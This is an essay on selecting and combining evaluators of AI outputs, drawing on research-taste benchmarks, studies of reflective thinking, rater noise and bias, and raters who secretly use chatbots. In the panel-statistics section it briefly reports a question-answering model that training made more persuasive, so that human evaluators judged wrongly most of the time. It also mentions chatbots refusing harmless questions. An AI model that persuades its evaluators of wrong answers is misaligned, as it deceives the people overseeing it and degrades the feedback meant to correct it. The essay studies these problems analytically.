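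The models' disagreements with the researchers also followed a pattern. Both were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often judged by that anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Since its overall score was 60 percent, it must have been right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Random guessing would have got about 9 right. When the researchers hid the question, models improved on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

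Models and researchers also seemed to choose proposals for different qualities. The researchers tended to choose proposals that the models rated as novel, but their choices had little relation to the models' ratings of importance. The models' own choices closely followed their importance ratings. This may partly be because a model's general impression of a proposal influences how important it rates that proposal.

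General ability does not seem to be enough for a model to match researchers' choices between proposals. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 scored below chance on the pairs of proposals that answered the same question. If that result was not just random variation, the model could tell those proposals apart but tended to choose the ones researchers rejected, and greater general ability would not necessarily correct this.

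Other tests of research judgement define the right answer differently, and the models' standing changes as a result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored decisions by their results. A model or a human expert designed a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, and the same AI coding agent carried them out in either case. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human experts to reach the same result. This estimate comes from only eight tasks, and the model could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient as those experts. A model may therefore be excellent at choosing the next experiment but poor at predicting which proposal a safety researcher will like.

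*TastyBench* ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning by how quickly they gathered citations, and checks whether a model's choices produce a similar ranking. This avoids relying on a few raters, but fashionable subjects and famous authors also attract citations. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models predicted broad directions much better than specific methods. This standard assumes that researchers pursued the best ideas, so a brilliant proposal that everyone overlooked would count as a miss.

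AI evaluators also add noise to such tests. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, published by the American research institute Ai2 in October 2026, reports that small changes in how researchers set up the evaluation can produce very different verdicts on the same idea.

Noise among human evaluators can be just as misleading. In a separate exercise, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time. Random choices would have produced the same even split, so the result does not show that the two kinds were equally good.

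### Did anyone measure reflection?

None of these comparisons appears to have used the Cognitive Reflection Test or asked human evaluators for a quick verdict before a considered one. The studies therefore cannot show whether experts who disagreed with lay people thought harder, knew more or had better first impressions.

Several studies did record evaluation time. GDPval's experts spent over an hour on each comparison on average and wrote detailed reasons, but still disagreed in a substantial share of cases. TASTE's researchers had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes per proposal, and another hour to discuss them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of TASTE doubted that the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

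In the study of psychological depth, the fastest student typically took 108 seconds per pair of stories and the slowest took 418. A pair contained about 1,000 words, which most adults take around four minutes to read, so the fastest student either read exceptionally fast or often skimmed. The researchers used the times to check the quality of the work, and found that leaving out any one student changed the overall result by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

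TASTE varied how much its AI evaluators reasoned. Fable 5 matched 48 percent of the labels at a low reasoning setting and 60 percent at the highest. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing proposals side by side and when scoring them one at a time. The lack of consistent improvement in the other models would be expected if they were applying the wrong criteria more thoroughly.

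The closest equivalent for people was the discussion stage, because researchers recorded a verdict before and after it. But a discussion supplies new facts and another person's opinion as well as time to think. When a partner pointed out that a researcher had misread a proposal, the correction may have depended very little on how reflective the researcher was. A study that gave some researchers an extra hour alone and others an hour with a colleague could separate the effect of time to think from the effect of discussion.

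## Who should evaluate which AI outputs?

There is little direct evidence on whether reflective people are better at judging AI outputs. The argument for choosing them therefore depends largely on the premises that quick ratings follow feeling, that reflection corrects those ratings, and that some people reflect more reliably than others.

### The three premises

Feeling seems to influence quick ratings. For example, people gave higher ratings to replies that took their side in a quarrel. But other influences have little to do with feeling. Crowdworkers penalised short answers more than major factual errors, perhaps because they took length as a sign of thoroughness. AI evaluators often favour answers in one position over the other, which can be explained without supposing that they have feelings. An evaluator who learned to ignore every emotion could still be misled by length or position.

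The second premise is weaker. When Bago and De Neys recorded both first and final answers, people seldom corrected their mistakes. Telling people to reflect deeply helped only slightly in Lawson and colleagues' study, and philosophers told to reflect still showed order effects. Reflection did help people tell false headlines from true ones, presumably because they knew enough to notice what was implausible. So reflection can correct a first impression, but mainly when evaluators have the relevant knowledge and something makes them doubt it.

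The third premise has the best support. On problems that invite statistical errors, high scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test did much better than low scorers. But able people seem to succeed more by getting the answer right at first than by correcting a wrong one. Hiring high scorers might therefore work even though the argument for it is partly wrong. It would work best on problems like those in these experiments, which have a correct answer that a person can reach by thinking.

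### Choosing people by their reflectiveness

The Cognitive Reflection Test is an awkward hiring tool because its questions require arithmetic, so a low scorer may be hasty or may just be bad with numbers. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, add that many research participants have already seen the questions. They developed an alternative test, partly to reduce the overlap with numeracy. One of its questions asks what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. The tempting answer is first, but the correct answer is second. New questions also become familiar, and an applicant working at home can ask a chatbot for the answers.

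The overlap with numeracy matters less when the evaluation itself involves arithmetic. An evaluator checking a paracetamol answer may have to multiply 12 tablets by 500 mg, so a test of numeracy would be useful there anyway. The overlap matters more for tasks that require no arithmetic, such as judging whether a message to a grieving person sounds cold.

A strict pass mark would also exclude most people, since few of Frederick's participants answered all three questions correctly. Average scores differed widely between universities, so a developer that required full marks would probably hire a socially narrower group, whose tastes might differ from those of its chatbot's users.

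Need for cognition measures people's motivation to think, not their ability. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) used an 18-item version with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Jones and colleagues found that people who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points less likely to let an AI assistant change their answer. People who rated their own expertise higher tended to give more accurate first answers but were no more resistant to persuasion.

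However, people who resist persuasion are not necessarily more accurate, because they may also reject good corrections. People who enjoy thinking may also still leave it to AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that need for cognition did not predict whether people used AI for a task, while a favourable attitude to AI did. Job applicants can also easily guess which questionnaire answers an employer would like.

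Evidence on open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider views and evidence that conflict with one's own, is harder to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues measured it in their study of AI-written plans, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). In their adjusted analysis, higher scorers were less likely to give accurate feedback, with an odds ratio of 0.72. But the researchers may have coded accurate and inaccurate feedback the wrong way round in this analysis. If they did, the odds ratio would be 1 / 0.72 = 1.39, and open-minded people would have done better. Need for cognition was only marginally associated with accuracy. High scorers were also less likely to revise their first rating, which could mean that they were stubborn or that they had rated more carefully to begin with.

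Attitudes to AI may be more useful for selecting evaluators. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. Sceptics were more accurate than people who viewed AI favourably because they overlooked fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so suspicion improved accuracy more than it would where most outputs are right. Participants who had not taken the attitude survey performed much like those who favoured AI, which suggests that a developer recruiting online without screening may get fairly trusting evaluators.

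Selecting evaluators for accuracy can also change the demographics of a panel. In the same study, men were more accurate than women, people aged 35 to 54 were more accurate than younger adults, and Black participants were less accurate than Asian American participants. These are average differences on one task about emissions tables, and they do not justify rejecting any individual applicant. But if a developer chose evaluators by their scores on such a task and then used them to judge humour or politeness, the panel could be skewed for no good reason.

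Testing applicants on a sample of the actual work, with some known errors in it, would avoid several of these problems. Developers could also watch how applicants read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked mouse movements and found that evaluators re-read at least one of the two responses in about half of the comparisons. Evaluators agreed more on comparisons that involved re-reading and less on those with long reading times. However, they mostly re-read the response they eventually chose, so some may have been looking for reasons to confirm a choice they had already made.

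### Five kinds of evaluator

Domain experts know what to look for. The non-experts in the emissions study caught 82 percent of mistyped figures and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Reflecting for longer would not have helped someone who misunderstood the rules. The main objections to using experts are that they are expensive and scarce, and that people are tempted to defer to them outside their field. A pharmacist can judge whether a dose is safe, but has no special authority on whether an answer is friendly enough.

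Reflective generalists are easier to find, and one person can check many kinds of output. They can notice that a total is wrong, that two paragraphs contradict each other, or that a conclusion doesn't follow. But they may not know the fact that would expose an error. Non-experts can still do some specialised work. Beck reports in a dissertation that combining AI-generated labels with non-experts' checks can substantially reduce the need for domain experts.

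A representative sample of the public can show what chatbot users of different ages, religions and levels of education find clear or insulting, which a small group of specialists can't reliably guess. But most members of the public have no reason to know specialist facts, such as the maximum safe dose of paracetamol. A majority may also approve of an output that harms a minority.

Users know why they asked and, eventually, whether the answer helped. A patient can report that arthritis made the instructions impossible to follow, which a doctor might never have considered. But users usually rate an answer before they know the result, and they may reward flattery. Their ratings also leave out other people. When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, for example, the friend doesn't rate the answer but may be affected by it.

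AI evaluators are cheap and don't get tired. In a comment on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, Matthew Braham describes having Claude grade one question from his ethics exam across 49 scripts. He concluded that Claude had graded better than he had, because he had been lenient towards neat handwriting, harsh towards scrawls, and strict or generous in runs. This was one teacher's informal test, but much of what he describes is ordinary noise in human judgement. The main objection to AI evaluators is that they can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. For example, one nearly always preferred the reasoning model's story, while human readers were divided.

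### Being right and having the standing to decide

These five groups are partly candidates for different jobs. Pharmacists should judge a dose because they are likely to be right about it. Citizens should have a say in whether a chatbot may argue for a political party, even if they know little about politics, because they will have to live with the result. A test of reflection cannot measure whether someone is entitled to that say.

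In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a machine can behave intelligently does not depend on who evaluates it, but whether it is aligned or safe depends on criteria that people have to work out through deliberation. They conclude that developers cannot assume that methods suited to the first question also suit the second.

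This goes slightly too far if it means that safety involves no questions of fact. Six grams of paracetamol a day can damage the liver, whatever a public assembly decides. But the facts don't settle how much risk a chatbot should let an informed adult take, or how often it should refuse harmless questions to avoid answering a dangerous one.

Developers have sometimes tried to involve the public in such choices. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a model on principles with wide support. Participants voted on one another's statements without discussing them, so the process was closer to a poll than to deliberation. A citizens' assembly, whose members hear from experts and argue with one another, would give people more chance to change their minds, but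 it would involve fewer people and cost more per person.

Datasets of diverse preferences record who likes what. For PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated their conversations with language models and answered questions about themselves. Researchers can therefore check whether some group rates a model badly even though its average rating is high. The average alone doesn't show this. If nine people rate a joke 6 out of 7 and the one person it mocks rates it 1, the average is still 5.5.

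Researchers often cannot check this because papers don't report who the evaluators were. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed 284 papers by hand and more than 1,800 others with the help of a language model. It found widespread gaps in reporting, including on who supplied the judgements.

A panel that represents the public will include people who misread answers or know little about the subject. Treating their factual errors as legitimate differences of opinion would teach a model those errors. One solution is to let a broad group write the rules, then have evaluators with the relevant skills decide whether an output follows them.

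### When a first reaction is the right evidence

For some outputs, the developer wants to know the evaluator's immediate reaction. If people laugh at a joke, that is good evidence that they find it funny. An evaluator who analyses the joke for ten minutes may produce a theory of why it ought to be funny, much as students who analysed strawberry jams moved away from the experts' ratings. Similarly, if a true message calms a frightened patient, the patient has not made an error that reflection needs to correct.

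A hurt reaction shows that a chatbot's remark has offended someone, but not that the chatbot was wrong to make it, since accurate information about a person's family or religion may also hurt. A reader can also recognise an insult on reflection, for instance after learning the history of a phrase that seemed harmless. Developers should therefore record the first reaction before asking whether the remark was acceptable.

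It matters whose reactions an evaluation records. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six evaluators compared responses to programming requests on qualities such as tone and mental effort, and were told not to judge correctness. They judged which response would suit a user described in writing, so they were predicting someone else's reaction. That may be good enough for the tone of a programming assistant, but for a condolence message it would be better to ask people who have recently lost someone, provided they are willing.

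First reactions also vary from day to day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. If each person has a stable preference and makes independent mistakes in reporting it, they report it correctly 80 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), by the same calculation used for GDPval's experts.

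On these assumptions, even an evaluator who knew a user's tastes perfectly would match only 80 percent of that user's ratings. People were less consistent when they had called one response only slightly better, so the researchers left those choices out when they tested models.

### What more evaluators can and cannot fix

Adding evaluators is the usual remedy for inconsistency. Suppose three people judge whether an answer is correct, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

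0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The panel of three ordinary evaluators is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time, and may be a better choice than one slightly more reflective evaluator who is right 75 percent of the time.

The gain disappears if the evaluators make the same mistakes. If two of them always give the same answer, that answer always wins, and the panel is right only 70 percent of the time. Majority voting lowers accuracy when individuals do worse than chance. People evaluating a question-answering model that had become more persuasive through training were wrong 58.5 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of three such people would be right only about 37 percent of the time.

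Averaging ratings has the same limitation. Suppose people tend to rate polished answers 0.5 points too high on a seven-point scale, and individual ratings vary around that inflated average with a standard deviation of 1.2. With nine raters, the standard error, which measures how much the panel's average would vary by chance, is

1.2 / √9 = 0.4.

The table combines this random error with the shared bias by squaring both, adding them and taking the square root.

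| Raters | Standard error | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.5 | 1.30 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

Going from one rater to nine halves the total error, but the next 91 raters reduce it by only 0.13 points. By then a developer would do better to recruit raters who don't share the bias, or to give the panel a way to check the answers. This is a practical argument for mixed panels, separate from the argument about standing. However, a panel can be mixed in age and nationality and still share a bias toward polished prose.

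### Evaluators who secretly use AI

A panel may also lose its independence if its members consult the same chatbot. According to Futurism, a spokeswoman for Mercor, which recruits contractors to help train AI models, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs. She did not say how common this was.

Research on surveys suggests that the problem depends heavily on where a developer recruits. In 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) gave a short survey about drones and privacy to about 50 people each on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They suspected AI use if someone repeatedly copied and pasted text in a telling way or admitted to using AI. They suspected 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk. Everyone on Prolific denied using AI. Across the whole study, the suspected users'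 answers were unusually similar. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected users chose a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 participants.

Simple precautions had mixed results. None of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked not to use AI was suspected of using it, but with only four suspected users in the original group, this could be chance. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5 percent of participants of using AI, and 29.4 percent gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Looking for people who finished too quickly would not have worked either, since suspected users typically took longer than the others.

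Secret AI use is probably harder to detect in ratings than in written answers. An evaluator can photograph two outputs, ask a chatbot which is better and click its choice without pasting anything. The developer would then be paying a person to pass on the chatbot's opinion, and the chatbot might even run on the model being assessed. Including outputs with known errors would reveal evaluators who rely on a weak model, but not those who rely on a good one.

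Who produced a judgement may matter even if the judgement is good. Eric Schwitzgebel, the philosopher who ran the trolley experiments with Cushman, made a similar point about philosophical writing in 2026. In a post that Daily Nous quotes at length, he argues that an expert's authorship is "evidence that the view is worth thinking about", even if an AI could have produced the same words. Readers don't have time to check everything, so they need some indication of how far to trust the evidence in front of them. Schwitzgebel adds that approving a text is much more passive than writing one. An expert choosing each word draws on sensitivities they may not be able to describe, which merely approving a chatbot's draft doesn't require.

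In the comments, Dale Miller objected that once a good journal has accepted a paper, its authorship adds much less evidence. Another commenter replied that published papers still vary greatly in quality, and that the author has usually thought harder about the subject than any reviewer. Eli Alshanetsky agreed that human word choice is valuable, but worried that journals have no reliable way to verify it and would end up trusting people they know. Braham asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still be worth reading if an AI had found it. Mathematicians have good reason to read an important proof even if an AI found it.

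Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest where readers cannot check the content. Once someone has verified a proof or a dose, an evaluator should judge it without regard to its author. Authorship is more informative for a long philosophical essay, where much depends on emphasis and on which objections the author thought worth answering. Even then, it is mainly a reason to start reading, so an evaluator whose job is to read the whole text should give it less weight, and developers lose little by hiding the author's identity during a comparison.

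His point about passive approval applies more directly to the ratings. A person's rating is useful partly because it reflects that person's knowledge or reaction. If a chatbot supplied the rating and the person merely agreed, the developer doesn't get the evidence it paid for, even if the rating is correct.

### Matching evaluators to outputs

Evaluators of factual outputs should know the answer or be able to look it up. Experts can identify the facts that matter, such as the daily limit for paracetamol, and careful non-experts or AI evaluators can then check many answers against them. Reflectiveness is useful because the evaluator has to notice that "two tablets every four hours" adds up to 12 a day. Such facts don't depend on public opinion, so the answer would be dangerous even if most people believed that 12 tablets were safe.

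Technical work, such as a legal brief or a computer program, often needs an expert both to set the criteria and to judge the work. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work of three intended levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Practising lawyers matched the intended order 66.9 percent of the time when they chose between two pieces of work, and 54.2 percent when they scored each piece against a detailed rubric. Choosing took less than half as long as scoring. AI evaluators also did better with direct comparisons.

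The more analytical procedure did worse here. But the researchers judged the procedures against the quality they had tried to produce by varying their instructions to the model, and the rubrics may not have covered what those instructions changed. A lawyer who judges a persuasive brief as a whole could also miss a false citation. For technical work, a developer could combine the two methods by having experts compare whole outputs, and by checking separately for errors that would make an output unusable. Computer programs can go through automatic tests first, so that experts spend their time on what the tests miss.

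Aesthetic outputs need enough readers from the intended audience to show how much tastes vary. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, all seven students preferred the same story in only three of 60 pairs. Random choices would have produced about one unanimous pair. In another pair, all seven agreed on which story showed more empathy, but two still preferred the other story overall. A publisher might therefore ask writers to identify clichés and readers to say whether they wanted to keep reading, without expecting either group to settle which story was better for everyone.

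Moral outputs usually raise several of these questions. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to tell their sister that her husband has been gambling. A debt adviser can check the answer's claims about joint accounts. An ethicist may notice that it leaves out the couple's children. People who have been in the sister's position can say whether they would have wanted to know, and the user can judge whether they could bear to follow the advice. A broader public should decide whether chatbots give firm verdicts on such matters at all. An AI evaluator can then check whether the reply follows the agreed rules, and the developer can record where people disagreed instead of training the model on a single average score.
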